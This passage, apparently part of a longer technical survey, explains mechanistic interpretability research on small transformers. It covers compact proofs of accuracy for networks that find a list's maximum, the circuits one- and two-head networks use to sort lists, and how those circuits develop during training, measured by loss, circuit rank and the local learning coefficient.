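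The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. This brute-force method needs no understanding of the network and gives its exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take $2^{148}$ operations, about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

A much shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. Take the list 7, 3, 9, 4 and some wrong answer $c$, and ignore the small effects of position. The network prefers $c$ to 9 only if

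$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\, g_j(c) > 0.$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score of the number in position $j$. The term $g_j(c)$ is how much full attention to that number, together with the direct path, favours $c$ over 9. The softmax denominator is positive and the same for every position, so it doesn't affect the sign.

Each number in the list adds its own term to this sum. In the list 7, 3, 9, 4, replacing the 7 and the 3 with two copies of whichever has the larger term can't lower the total. So if the network is right on both 7, 7, 9, 4 and 3, 3, 9, 4, it must also be right on 7, 3, 9, 4.

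The same argument works for every list. The proof has to check only the maximum, the last number, one other number and how many copies of that other number there are. That leaves about 180,000 combinations, not counting order. To account for position, the proof assumes the worst possible order for each combination. It calculates the QK and OV tables once and looks up their entries for each combination.

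This proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The researchers call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The guarantee is below the true accuracy because the proof counts the list 7, 3, 9, 4 as a mistake if the network fails on either substitute list, even when it gets the original right.

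The same method works on longer lists. In under two minutes, it guaranteed 94.1% accuracy for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

### Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

The other 100 of the 102 proof strategies avoid checking all combinations of three numbers. They rely on small numbers receiving little attention, so it hardly matters which ones a list contains. For each maximum, such a proof groups together all numbers that are at least a certain distance below it and assumes that each has the most harmful OV effect found in the group.

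In one of the networks, full attention to the maximum usually puts the right logit at least 7 ahead of any other, while full attention to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. If the smaller number is one below the maximum, it gets about a third of the maximum's attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13, still enough to overturn a lead of 7. If it is three below, the 43 shrinks to about 1.1, which is too little to overturn that lead.

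A proof that groups numbers in this way can't certify lists whose two largest distinct numbers are close together, so it counts those lists as mistakes. If the proof requires a gap of at least three, about 12% of all lists count as mistakes from the start.

The table gives the average results for some of the strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
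| Check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Group them, but treat related quantities separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Group them and use only the main QK pattern, with a careful error bound | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Group them and use only the main QK pattern, with a cheap error bound | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The two proofs that simplify the QK table are no shorter overall at this size, because they still calculate the whole OV table.

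The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on the last number in the list. If the last number is 4, the terms are 10 and −9, and if it is 5, they are 0 and 1. The lead is 1 in both cases, but adding the smallest value of each term gives 0 − 9 = −9. The better proof avoids this by moving the part of the second term that depends on the last number into the first before taking the minimum.

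A shorter proof leaves out details about the network, so its guarantee must hold even in the worst case for those details. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces each unexplained part with the value that does the most damage, which is a much harsher test than an ordinary ablation.

Proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to give weaker guarantees, because the researchers had used that understanding to make the proofs shorter. Among proofs of the same type, a more accurate explanation gave a stronger guarantee. For example, proofs that kept only a single pattern from the QK table gave better guarantees for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern. For one such type of proof, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees between networks with lists of four, and for 22% to 42% with longer lists or a larger vocabulary.

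### How small errors add up

The weakest guarantees come from proofs that don't multiply out the four matrices of the QK circuit. After the researchers removed the main patterns from these matrices, what was left looked like random noise.

In one network, they compared several ways to bound how much this noise can change the difference between two attention scores. These figures are for scores before the usual division by a constant, where a difference of one between two numbers changes the score by about 7.

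| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent difference in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound the effect of one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The actual error is about a quarter of a step, too small to matter much. But with a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number that is 13 less than the maximum gets more attention than the maximum. Only about 40% of lists have a gap of more than 13 between their two largest distinct numbers. For this network, replacing the bound of 5.67 with 97 lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

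The bounds grow so quickly because positive and negative errors mostly cancel in the real product, while a worst-case bound must cover the case where they all add up. Suppose every entry in the four matrices were 1 or −1 at random. Each entry of their product would be a sum of $32^3$, or 32,768, terms. Its size would typically be about 181 but could reach 32,768.

An explanation of why the errors cancel would give a better bound. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation, because the errors have no structure to describe. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this approach in its work on mechanistic estimates.

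### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation by the proofs it makes possible. A better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee for the same amount of computation. ARC's surprise accounting also rewards short explanations but doesn't require a proof.

The researchers measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the separate values it takes from the network without explanation. Brute force needs 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, about $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof needs three 64-by-64 tables and some smaller ones for position, about $2^{14}$ values in all. Some of the proofs that simplify the QK table need only about $2^{12}$. Across the strategies, shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained.

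The measure also showed where the explanation was incomplete. The researchers knew that the OV circuit copies numbers, but could not explain how it copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries. Without that explanation, they found no way to bound its behaviour with little computation, so every proof required calculating the full OV table.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, but noise in the QK circuit can also weaken the guarantee when the explanation is largely right. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insight into the networks, so the method is better for testing explanations than for finding them.

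Later studies have used compact proofs mainly to evaluate explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used them to compare rival explanations of networks that compose permutations, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* extended the approach to an MLP.

In all these studies, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which learns one shared set of features to describe a network's activity in several layers. The proof treats each neuron as if only its most influential feature mattered and counts the effects of the other features as error.

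In a language model with 33 million weights, the most influential feature accounted for only about 30% of the total effect on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate these effects raised the share to 80%, but made its description of the network's activity about 20% less accurate. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about a whole model.

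### Other networks that find a maximum

Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) asked readers to analyze two attention-only transformers that find the maximum of a list with 100% accuracy. The easier network has one layer and takes single digits as input. The harder one has two layers and takes numbers up to 99, split into tens and ones digits. The puzzle page doesn't include a solution.

An unsigned analysis, *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*, covers part of the easier network, which has four attention heads. On each of 10,000 sampled lists, one head gave more attention to a copy of the largest digit than to any smaller digit. On average, 99% of its attention went to positions holding the maximum. Two of the other heads attended mostly to special markers in the input, and the last divided its attention between markers and digits.

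This is strong evidence for the first half of the circuit. The second half is still a hypothesis, because the analysis includes a method for checking whether the OV circuit copies the chosen digit but no results. Checking every case would be easy, since there are only 100,000 possible lists of five digits.

Thaker (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, trained similar one-layer networks. On lists of two or three numbers, accuracy levelled off at about 96%, and most mistakes involved numbers close together, such as answering 53 for the list 53, 54. In a list of two, the required lead in attention score is $\log 1 = 0$, so any lead gives the larger number most of the attention. In the failed example that Thaker plotted, the attention was split between the two numbers, which suggests that the network had not learned to order them clearly.

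Networks trained on lists of one to ten numbers were more accurate, at about 99.92%. Thaker suggests this is because their training data contained more pairs of neighbouring numbers. If a network trains only on lists of two and the list 44, 45 is missing, it never trains on those numbers together, but the pair has many other chances to appear in longer lists. Thaker did not test this explanation separately.

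A one-layer network with one head did much worse when it had to compare two five-digit numbers and write out the larger one digit by digit. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and it often mixed digits from the two numbers. For 80828 and 31326, for example, it output 81826. Each digit matched the one in the same position in one of the two numbers, so the network seemed to select which number to copy from separately for each digit.

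With two layers and two heads per layer, accuracy rose to almost 100%. Thaker proposes that the larger network can remember which number was greater and keep copying from it, but the attention plots don't establish this. Thaker also added the layer and the extra heads together, so it is unclear which change raised the accuracy.

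## A one-layer transformer that sorts a list

A transformer that can find the largest number in a list is close to being able to sort the list. To sort, it has to find the smallest number first and then, at each later step, the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, and a single attention head can do both.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* trains a transformer on sequences such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8 to predict each number after the separator (SEP). The loss excludes the predictions made at the unsorted numbers, because the transformer could only guess what comes next, and the prediction made at the final 8, because the sorted list is already complete.

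The OV circuit copies the attended number, as in the network that finds a maximum. The QK circuit has to be more complicated because sorting needs a different row of the QK table for each current number, while the maximum-finding network could use almost the same row for all of them. The row for 5 should have its highest score at 6, lower scores at 7, 8 and so on, and very low scores at 5 and everything below. The row for 20 should have its highest score at 21.

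### Tracing the list 8, 3, 5

A simple made-up table of scores illustrates the algorithm step by step. In each number's row, any larger number scores 10 minus the difference between the two, and everything else scores 0. The separator has its own row, where each number scores 10 minus itself. The head then works through the list as follows.

| Current token | Tokens in view | Their scores | Attention weights | Prediction |
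|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 8, 3, 5, SEP | 2, 7, 5, 0 | 0.875 on the 3, 0.118 on the 5, 0.006 on the 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3 | 5, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0.952 on the 5, 0.047 on the 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5 | 7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.995 on the 8 | 8 |

At the separator, the head has no current number to compare with, so its scores only have to fall as the numbers get larger. This is the maximum-finding circuit with the order reversed.

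At later steps, the head can also attend to numbers that the transformer has already written, but it gives them low scores because none is larger than the current number. When the current number is 5, for example, 3 and 5 get low scores on both sides of the separator. The current number alone therefore determines which numbers remain, so the head doesn't have to locate the end of the unsorted list or track what has been written.

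No number in the list is larger than the final 8, so at that position all seven tokens score 0 and get equal attention. This raises the logits for 3, 5 and 8 by the same amount, so the prediction is arbitrary.

### One head is enough

Two groups found this algorithm in trained networks in January 2023. At a hackathon, Bagiński and Kolly trained one-layer transformers without an MLP on fixed-length lists without repeated numbers (*One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*). In their networks, each number attends to larger numbers in the unsorted list, most strongly to those closest to it in size. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and networks with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

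Bagiński and Kolly also trained networks with no attention layer. Such a network has only the direct path from the current token to the logits, so it always predicts the same next number after a 5, whatever else the list contains. For random lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, the best prediction it can make is the current number plus one, which is right only about 20% of the time, so doing better requires attention.

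An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it does with the number it finds. Qi and Zhong, who worked on the same problem at a bootcamp that month, calculated both circuits from the weights. One of their networks sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 14. It has one head and about 15,000 weights, with no MLP or normalisation.

Qi and Zhong calculated a separate QK table for each position in the sorted list. In every table, the high scores are where the attended number is larger than the current one, and within each row these scores mostly fall as the attended number grows. The largest entries in the OV table are on the diagonal, so each attended number mainly raises its own logit. As in the networks that find a maximum, a number's position in the unsorted list has very little effect on its score.

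The network correctly sorted all 3,003 sets of ten different numbers that can be chosen from fifteen. This check doesn't cover all of the roughly 10.9 billion possible input lists, but errors that depend on the order are unlikely if position matters so little. A greater worry is that the network probably saw all 3,003 sorted lists during training and could have memorised some of them. The regularity of the QK and OV tables is good evidence that it mostly did not.

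The one exception is the largest possible gap. Ten numbers from fifteen leave out only five, so neighbours in the sorted list can differ by at most 6. A gap of 6 occurs in only nine of the 3,003 lists, such as 0, 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14. For this gap, the QK scores wrongly make a number attend more strongly to itself than to the number that is 6 larger. The network still sorts these nine lists, most likely, Qi and Zhong think, because all nine were in its training data. Its loss was highest on the list beginning 0, 6, 7.

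The later paper *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* confirmed that one head is enough with a larger range of numbers. Its one-head network learned to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 with 100% accuracy in about 100 training steps, using the same circuits. The paper also partly explains what Bagiński and Kolly saw with more heads. In a three-head network, two heads divided the numbers between them, while the OV table of the third was roughly the negative of the other two combined.

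### Two heads that divide the numbers

The best-known sorting network comes from a series of monthly puzzles in which Callum McDougall asked readers to work out how a small trained transformer solves its task. The October 2023 puzzle was a network with one layer, two heads and no MLP that sorts lists of distinct numbers between 0 and 50. He published the solution that November in *Mech Interp Challenge*.

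The network follows the next-larger rule, but it splits the range of numbers between its two heads. One handles values from roughly 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest. This division develops only during training.

Even with the division, attention is unreliable for numbers that are close together. In the made-up table above, the scores of two neighbouring numbers differ by only 1. If the next two numbers in the list are 21 and 22, the 21 gets 73% of the attention they share, and small errors in the scores can easily reverse the order. This often happens in the trained network when three numbers in a list are close together. The smallest then attends more to the largest than to the middle one, even though the middle one should come next.

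The network usually gets these lists right anyway, because the OV circuit corrects the mistake. Attention to a number raises its own logit a lot, but it also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers a little and lowers those of slightly larger ones. Suppose the network has just written 20 and gives 45% of its attention to 21 and 55% to 22. Let full attention to a number add 10 to its own logit, add 4 to the logit of the number just below, and subtract 4 from that of the number just above. The logits then change as follows:

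$$\begin{aligned}\text{21:}\quad & 0.45\times 10 + 0.55\times 4 = 6.7,\\ \text{22:}\quad & 0.55\times 10 - 0.45\times 4 = 3.7.\end{aligned}$$

The network correctly predicts 21, although 22 got more attention. With these figures, it would make a mistake only if 22 got more than 70% of the attention. With plain copying, the limit would be 50%.

Someone who looked only at the attention weights would be misled into expecting errors on close numbers. A reader called Vlad K noticed the unexpected pattern and worked out why it does so little harm, which McDougall judged the best solution to the puzzle. The explanation comes from the OV table. A direct test would be to set the entries next to the diagonal to zero and check whether the network then fails on close numbers.

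The lists that the network sorts incorrectly contain large gaps between consecutive numbers in sorted order. McDougall attributes this to the training data, where such gaps are rare. When ten different numbers between 0 and 50 are chosen at random, only about one gap in 290 is larger than 20, so training does little to correct the scores for numbers that far apart.

Measurements in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, made on another network of the same design, support this explanation. The paper divides the network's QK tables into regions. The regions that matter only for large gaps determined less than 1% of the predictions in the training data. The average loss in those regions was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the others. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the right answer. In two of the rare regions, the scores rose with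 distance, so the head tended to score a larger number above the right one.

Some of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer networks have the opposite weakness. They do poorly on runs of consecutive numbers, which were also rare in their training. A sorting network's weaknesses therefore depend on how the researchers generated its training lists.

### Why repeated numbers are harder

The next-larger rule works only if every number in the list is different. Applied to 5, 3, 5, 8, it gives 3, 5, 8 and loses one of the 5s. After the network writes a 5, the correct next number depends on whether another 5 is still to come, and the current number alone doesn't determine that.

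Two lists of different lengths show why, as Gatmiry and colleagues point out, a single attention layer cannot solve this problem without positional information.

| Unsorted list | Written so far | Tokens in view | Right next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3, 5, 5 | two 3s, four 5s, one 8, SEP | 8 |
| 3, 5, 5, 5, 8 | 3, 5 | two 3s, four 5s, one 8, SEP | 5 |

The current number is 5 in both cases, and the tokens in view are the same. Without positional information, a 5 in the unsorted list is identical to a 5 that the network has written. The head therefore computes the same scores and the same average for both lists and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. This can't happen if all lists have the same length, but the network still has to infer the number of remaining copies from small differences in the proportions of the tokens.

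Positional information helps because it shows how many numbers the network has written. Qi and Zhong describe how to use it to extend the next-larger rule. The network counts the numbers in the unsorted list that are larger than the current one and compares this count with the number of places still to fill. If there are at least as many larger numbers as places, it writes the next larger number. Otherwise, it repeats the current one.

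To sort 5, 3, 5, 8, the network first writes 3 and 5. It then has two places left but only one number larger than 5, so it writes another 5. That leaves one place and one larger number, so it writes 8. A single attention head could in principle carry out this rule, but when Qi and Zhong trained networks on lists with repeats, they found a different algorithm that doesn't use the previous number.

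### Finding each place by counting

Qi and Zhong found this algorithm most clearly in a bidirectional network, in which every position has access to the whole input. The network has one layer with one head and sorts lists of one to ten digits, with repeats allowed. It outputs all the sorted numbers at once, with the smallest at the first position, the second-smallest at the second, and so on. No position has access to the other positions' outputs, so the network can't use the next-larger rule.

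For a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the network gives each candidate answer $x$ for the $m$-th place a logit that is close, up to scale, to

$$(m-\tfrac12)\,x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(0,\;a_i-x).$$

Each number in the list contributes nothing until $x$ exceeds it, and then a penalty that grows with $x$. When $x$ increases by one, the first term adds $m-\tfrac12$, and the sum subtracts one for every number in the list that is no larger than the old $x$. The total therefore rises while fewer than $m$ numbers are that small and falls once there are $m$ or more. It peaks exactly at the $m$-th smallest number, counting each copy of a repeated number separately.

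For the list 5, 3, 5, 8, the formula gives these scores:

| Place | $x=3$ | $x=4$ | $x=5$ | $x=6$ | $x=7$ | $x=8$ | $x=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **1.5** | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −4.5 | −7 | −10.5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 5 | **5.5** | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 9 | **10.5** | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Fourth | 10.5 | 13 | 15.5 | 16 | 16.5 | **17** | 16.5 |

The highest scores give 3, 5, 5, 8.

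An attention head can compute these scores by attending equally to all the numbers, so that the OV circuit adds up their contributions. The input begins with a start token, which can supply the term that grows with the place. The head computes an average instead of a sum, but dividing all the scores by the same total doesn't change which one is highest.

Qi and Zhong checked each of these parts against the weights. In the OV table, each digit's effect on the logits peaks at the digit itself and falls roughly linearly on either side, with the same slopes for all digits. This matches the formula apart from scale and an added linear term. The start token raises the logits of larger digits more than those of smaller ones. In the QK tables, the digits 0 to 8 get nearly equal attention at almost every place, and the attention to the start token, relative to the digits, grows almost linearly from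 one place to the next.

The digit 9 gets less attention than the others, but this does little harm because no candidate is larger than 9, so the term for 9 in the sum is always zero. The first place is a more serious exception, because the head attends more to smaller digits there. This suggests that it finds the minimum directly, as a head does at the separator. Qi and Zhong looked only at attention patterns for this place.

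The network sorted every list correctly in the first tests, but it made two mistakes on a further million lists from a generator that favours difficult cases. On a list of eight 9s and two 8s, it wrote only one 8. On a list of seven 9s and one 0, it wrote 0, 5 and then only 9s.

The formula helps to explain both mistakes because it leaves little room for error on these lists. For the second place in the first list, 8 should score only half a unit higher than 9. For the second place in the other list, the scores should rise by half a unit at each step from 0 to 9, which is almost flat compared with the other slopes, so a slight bend in the trained network's curves is enough to move the peak from 9 to 5.

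### Why the network that writes one number at a time did worse

Qi and Zhong also trained a network on lists with repeats in the usual format. Its loss was about 0.015, roughly fifty times that of the bidirectional network, even though its task should have been easier because all its lists had exactly ten digits and it could use the numbers it had already written. It correctly sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of the difficult ones.

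The difficult lists contain many copies of a few digits. Qi and Zhong first chose all the digits at random, and the network often switched from one digit to the next too early or too late on lists such as five 0s and five 1s. Only about one in 217,000 random lists of ten digits contains exactly two different digits, so such lists almost never appeared in training. The researchers then generated many of the training lists by choosing a random set of digits and drawing each list from it.

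The mistakes became rarer but didn't disappear. For example, given six 8s and four 9s, the network wrote seven 8s and three 9s. This was partly because the network was too small, and networks with a residual stream of 300 entries instead of 56 reached about 99.9% accuracy. Clipping the training loss, so that improving an answer that was already good enough didn't lower the loss further, raised accuracy to 100%.

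To explain the difference between the formats, Qi and Zhong looked at the QK table of the smaller network. For the digits 0 to 4, the attention is nearly equal, as the counting algorithm requires. For 5 to 9, larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, as in the next-larger rule. They therefore think the network combines the counting algorithm with a version of the next-larger rule that also uses positional information, though they are not completely sure.

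They suggest that the next-larger rule is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. A network that can attend to its own output starts with this rule and has trouble moving away from it, while the bidirectional network cannot use the rule at all. Plots of the QK table during training are consistent with this explanation. The next-larger pattern appears early, and the table later moves towards equal attention but reaches it only for the smaller digits.

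The evidence so far comes from pictures, and a half-changed table could have other causes. Qi and Zhong also tested this explanation with an intervention. They replaced the head's query with a fixed vector, so the attention scores could no longer depend on the number the network had just written, and the head could not follow the next-larger rule. The network's loss fell to about 0.0003 and its accuracy rose to 100%, though it should have done worse if access to that number were useful.

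The result is strong evidence that access to the previous number holds the network back. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mixture, because it shows that the counting algorithm works well on its own, not how the original network combines it with the other rule. Qi and Zhong derived a formula for the bidirectional network's logits, but not for the original network's. They found that the original network's OV table has the same peaked curves and that the separator plays a role similar to the start token's, but these findings don't explain how the network chooses between another 8 and the first 9.

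## How the sorting circuit forms during training

The finished sorting circuit doesn't show how it formed, or why its two heads handle separate ranges of numbers when each could copy them all. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* trained McDougall's two-head network again and recorded its QK and OV tables during training. It then varied the network and the training lists to see what changes how the heads divide the numbers.

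### The baseline network and its training lists

The baseline network has the same design as McDougall's and sorts lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Its residual stream has 96 entries, and each head uses vectors with 48 entries. The training set has 150,000 random lists. Each step uses 512 of them, so a full pass through the set takes about 293 steps.

The baseline also uses layer normalisation and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do little to lower the loss approach zero. Many researchers credit it with producing simpler networks, so the runs without it are an important comparison.

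The gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted lists matter most. For ten numbers drawn at random from 51, the average gap is 52/11, or about 4.7. The researchers made a second training set with an average gap of 2.2 by starting from random lists and repeatedly removing some of the lists with the widest gaps. They tested each network on both kinds of list, so one of the two tests always used lists unlike those in its training.

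### Measuring complexity

Besides the loss, the researchers tracked two measures of complexity. One is the circuit rank, which is the sum of the ranks of all the QK and OV tables. A table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Each table starts with a rank of 48, so the circuit rank of a two-head model, which has four tables, starts at 192.

The other measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the loss around a trained network's weights. If small changes to the weights in many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the network lies in a broad basin and has a low LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume follows

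$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Three made-up networks with only two weights show how it works.

| Loss | Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the area by | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 0.50 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 0.84 | 1/4 |

In the second network, $w_2$ has no effect on the loss, so the low-loss region is a strip instead of a disc and shrinks more slowly as the permitted error falls. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves. A network with a low LLC is simpler in the sense that its weights can be less precise, but its algorithm isn't necessarily shorter or easier for a person to read.

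Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with thousands of weights. The researchers instead start from the trained weights, take many small noisy training steps with a pull back towards the start, and average the loss over those steps. The LLC estimate is the average rise in loss above that of the trained weights, multiplied by a constant, which is about 82 for the baseline. An average rise of 0.5 would give an LLC of 41.

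These estimates have weaknesses. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training has not reached. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the pull towards the starting weights as ad hoc. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theory behind the noisy steps doesn't cover all neural networks, and that the results depend on settings that in principle should not matter. The sorting study therefore relies on whether the LLC rises or falls, not on its exact value.

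Some evidence also suggests that LLC estimates measure a real property of a model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding, and the relation was almost perfectly linear over much of training.

### From overlapping heads to separate ranges

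The baseline network goes through three stages. Its OV tables show them most clearly, because a positive entry on the diagonal means that a head copies that number.

| Stage | OV tables | Loss on lists like those in training | LLC | Circuit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | Diagonals begin to form | Falls quickly | Rises quickly | Constant |
| Overlapping heads | Clear diagonals that cover some of the same numbers | Almost constant | Almost constant | Constant |
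| Vocabulary splitting | Each diagonal is positive only in the head's own ranges | Falls further | Falls, then levels off | Falls |

The model learns rapidly for roughly the first hundred steps. In the next stage, both heads may raise the logit of 12 when they attend to a 12. After vocabulary splitting, only one of them does. The QK tables also break up into blocks that match each head's ranges. According to *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the local learning coefficient (LLC) begins to fall around step 1,000.

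As the attention heads divide up the numbers, the loss falls on lists like those in training but not on lists whose numbers are closer together.

The boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers placed them where they saw changes in the measures and in the appearance of the tables. They note that a rule based only on the measures' peaks and low points would not have separated the overlapping stage from the rest.

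### When one head starts to subtract

The network trained on lists with small gaps passes through the same three stages, but it forms more ranges and keeps changing after the third stage. One head's ranges continue to shrink, and the other head handles the numbers they no longer cover. The LLC continues to fall, and the loss on lists with ordinary gaps rises.

When the weaker head's ranges can't shrink any further, its OV diagonal becomes negative for all numbers, while the stronger head's becomes positive for all of them. The two QK tables are now similar, so both heads attend to much the same numbers. If the next number should be 12, for example, the stronger head raises the logit of 12 and the weaker one lowers it by a smaller amount. The researchers call this copy suppression, after a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2.

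They also switched the training lists to see whether either arrangement could turn into the other. When they continued training the baseline network on lists with small gaps, it developed copy suppression, but when they continued training the copy-suppressing network on ordinary lists, its heads did not go back to separate ranges.

The researchers give two possible reasons. One is that the copy-suppressing network has a lower LLC, which means it sits in a broader basin that is probably harder to leave. The other is that a head's ranges can shrink gradually until it changes role, while there seems to be no equally smooth way for it to change back.

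The LLC comparison is less reliable than it looks. Lau and colleagues point out that an LLC depends on the lists used to calculate it, and the researchers used each network's own training lists. The lower value may therefore partly reflect easier lists. The researchers also used different estimation settings for the two networks.

A three-head network trained on ordinary lists, rather than lists with small gaps, also developed copy suppression. Each head at first had its own range, but around step 5,900 the head with the smallest range turned into a copy-suppressing head. The loss on lists with small gaps fell, but the change did not show up in the LLC or the circuit rank. A four-head network also developed one copy-suppressing head, and much later another of its heads expanded to copy every number.

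### Why smaller gaps lead to more ranges

The researchers attribute the number of ranges to how sharply a head has to distinguish neighbouring numbers. Suppose the network has just written 10, and the next two numbers in sorted order are 12 and 15. If one head copies both equally well, it has to give 12 a higher attention score than 15. The difference between the two scores is the gap of 3 multiplied by the slope, which is how much the score falls when a number increases by one.

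A head can make its scores steeper by covering a smaller range. For example, the scores might fall evenly by 12 from one end of a range to the other.

| Width of the range | Slope | Lead of 12 over 15 | Share of their joint attention that goes to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 95% |

If the gaps were twice as wide, half the slope would give the same lead, so the ranges could be twice as wide too. Once the lead is large enough for softmax to put almost all the attention on the right number, a steeper slope hardly lowers the loss further. The slope multiplied by the average gap should therefore be about the same for every network that splits the numbers.

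To test this, the researchers measured how far the scores fall across each block of the QK tables and divided by its width. They weighted the blocks by how often the training lists use them, and then divided by the average weight in the QK tables so that networks with different overall scales could be compared. The line that best fits their results is

$$\text{slope}\times\text{average gap} = 0.468 + 0.004\times\text{average gap}.$$

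As the average gap grows eightfold, from 2.3 to 18.3, the product rises by only about 13%, from about 0.48 to 0.54. The width of the ranges increases roughly in proportion to the average gap.

These two findings support each other less than they seem to, because the slope is the fall in score across a range divided by the range's width. If the total fall stays about the same, wider ranges automatically have gentler slopes. The argument also assumes that all gaps in a list are equal and that the scores follow a straight line. It applies only to neighbours within the same range, because different heads supply the logits for numbers on opposite sides of a boundary.

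The explanation accounts for two otherwise puzzling results. Raising the number of tokens from 52 to 202 made the ranges wider but didn't change how many there were, while raising the length of the lists from 10 to 20 increased the number of ranges. For random lists of $n$ numbers, the average gap is about $1/(n+1)$ of the span from the smallest possible number to the largest. If the width of a range is proportional to the average gap, the number of ranges should depend on the length of the lists and not on how many numbers there are to choose from.

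The larger network didn't keep this arrangement. Later in training, one of its heads began to copy numbers across the whole span, and the researchers think the network had reached a different kind of solution.

A direct test would be to make a trained network's scores steeper or flatter and check whether this changes which gaps it sorts best. The researchers did not run this test, so the evidence for the explanation is a correlation across networks.

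### How much the gaps vary

The average gap doesn't determine which roles the heads take. The researchers built lists from gaps chosen within fixed limits, which let them change how much the gaps varied while keeping the average almost the same. They also compared lists of different lengths and lists filtered to have small gaps. The table shows some results for two-head networks. Where seeds disagreed, it gives the most common outcome.

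| Training lists | Average gap | Variance of the gaps | Roles at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One head sorts |
| Gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
| Gaps from 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| Gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Separate ranges |
| Filtered for small gaps | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
| Filtered for small gaps | 2.4 | 2.7 | Copy suppression |
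| Filtered for small gaps | 2.7 | 3.9 | Separate ranges |
| Random lists of 23 numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One head sorts |
| Random lists of 22 numbers | 2.3 | 2.6 | Separate ranges |

When one head sorts, the values in the other head's tables are orders of magnitude smaller, so that head is practically switched off. The first four rows show the effect of variance most clearly. The average gap is almost the same in all four, but as the gaps become more varied, the network changes from one working head to copy suppression, and then to two heads that handle separate ranges.

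The researchers think weight decay produces this order. On lists with little variation, a second head helps little, so weight decay shrinks it. The weakened head can't dominate even a small range of numbers, but it can still make small corrections to the other head across all numbers. On the most uniform lists, even these corrections help too little to justify the weights they need.

The sizes of the weights fit this explanation. The researchers classified the networks from their tables before comparing the weights of the weaker head with those of both heads together, and the three outcomes fell into separate bands. But they did not vary the strength of weight decay. If the explanation is right, doing so should move the boundaries between the bands.

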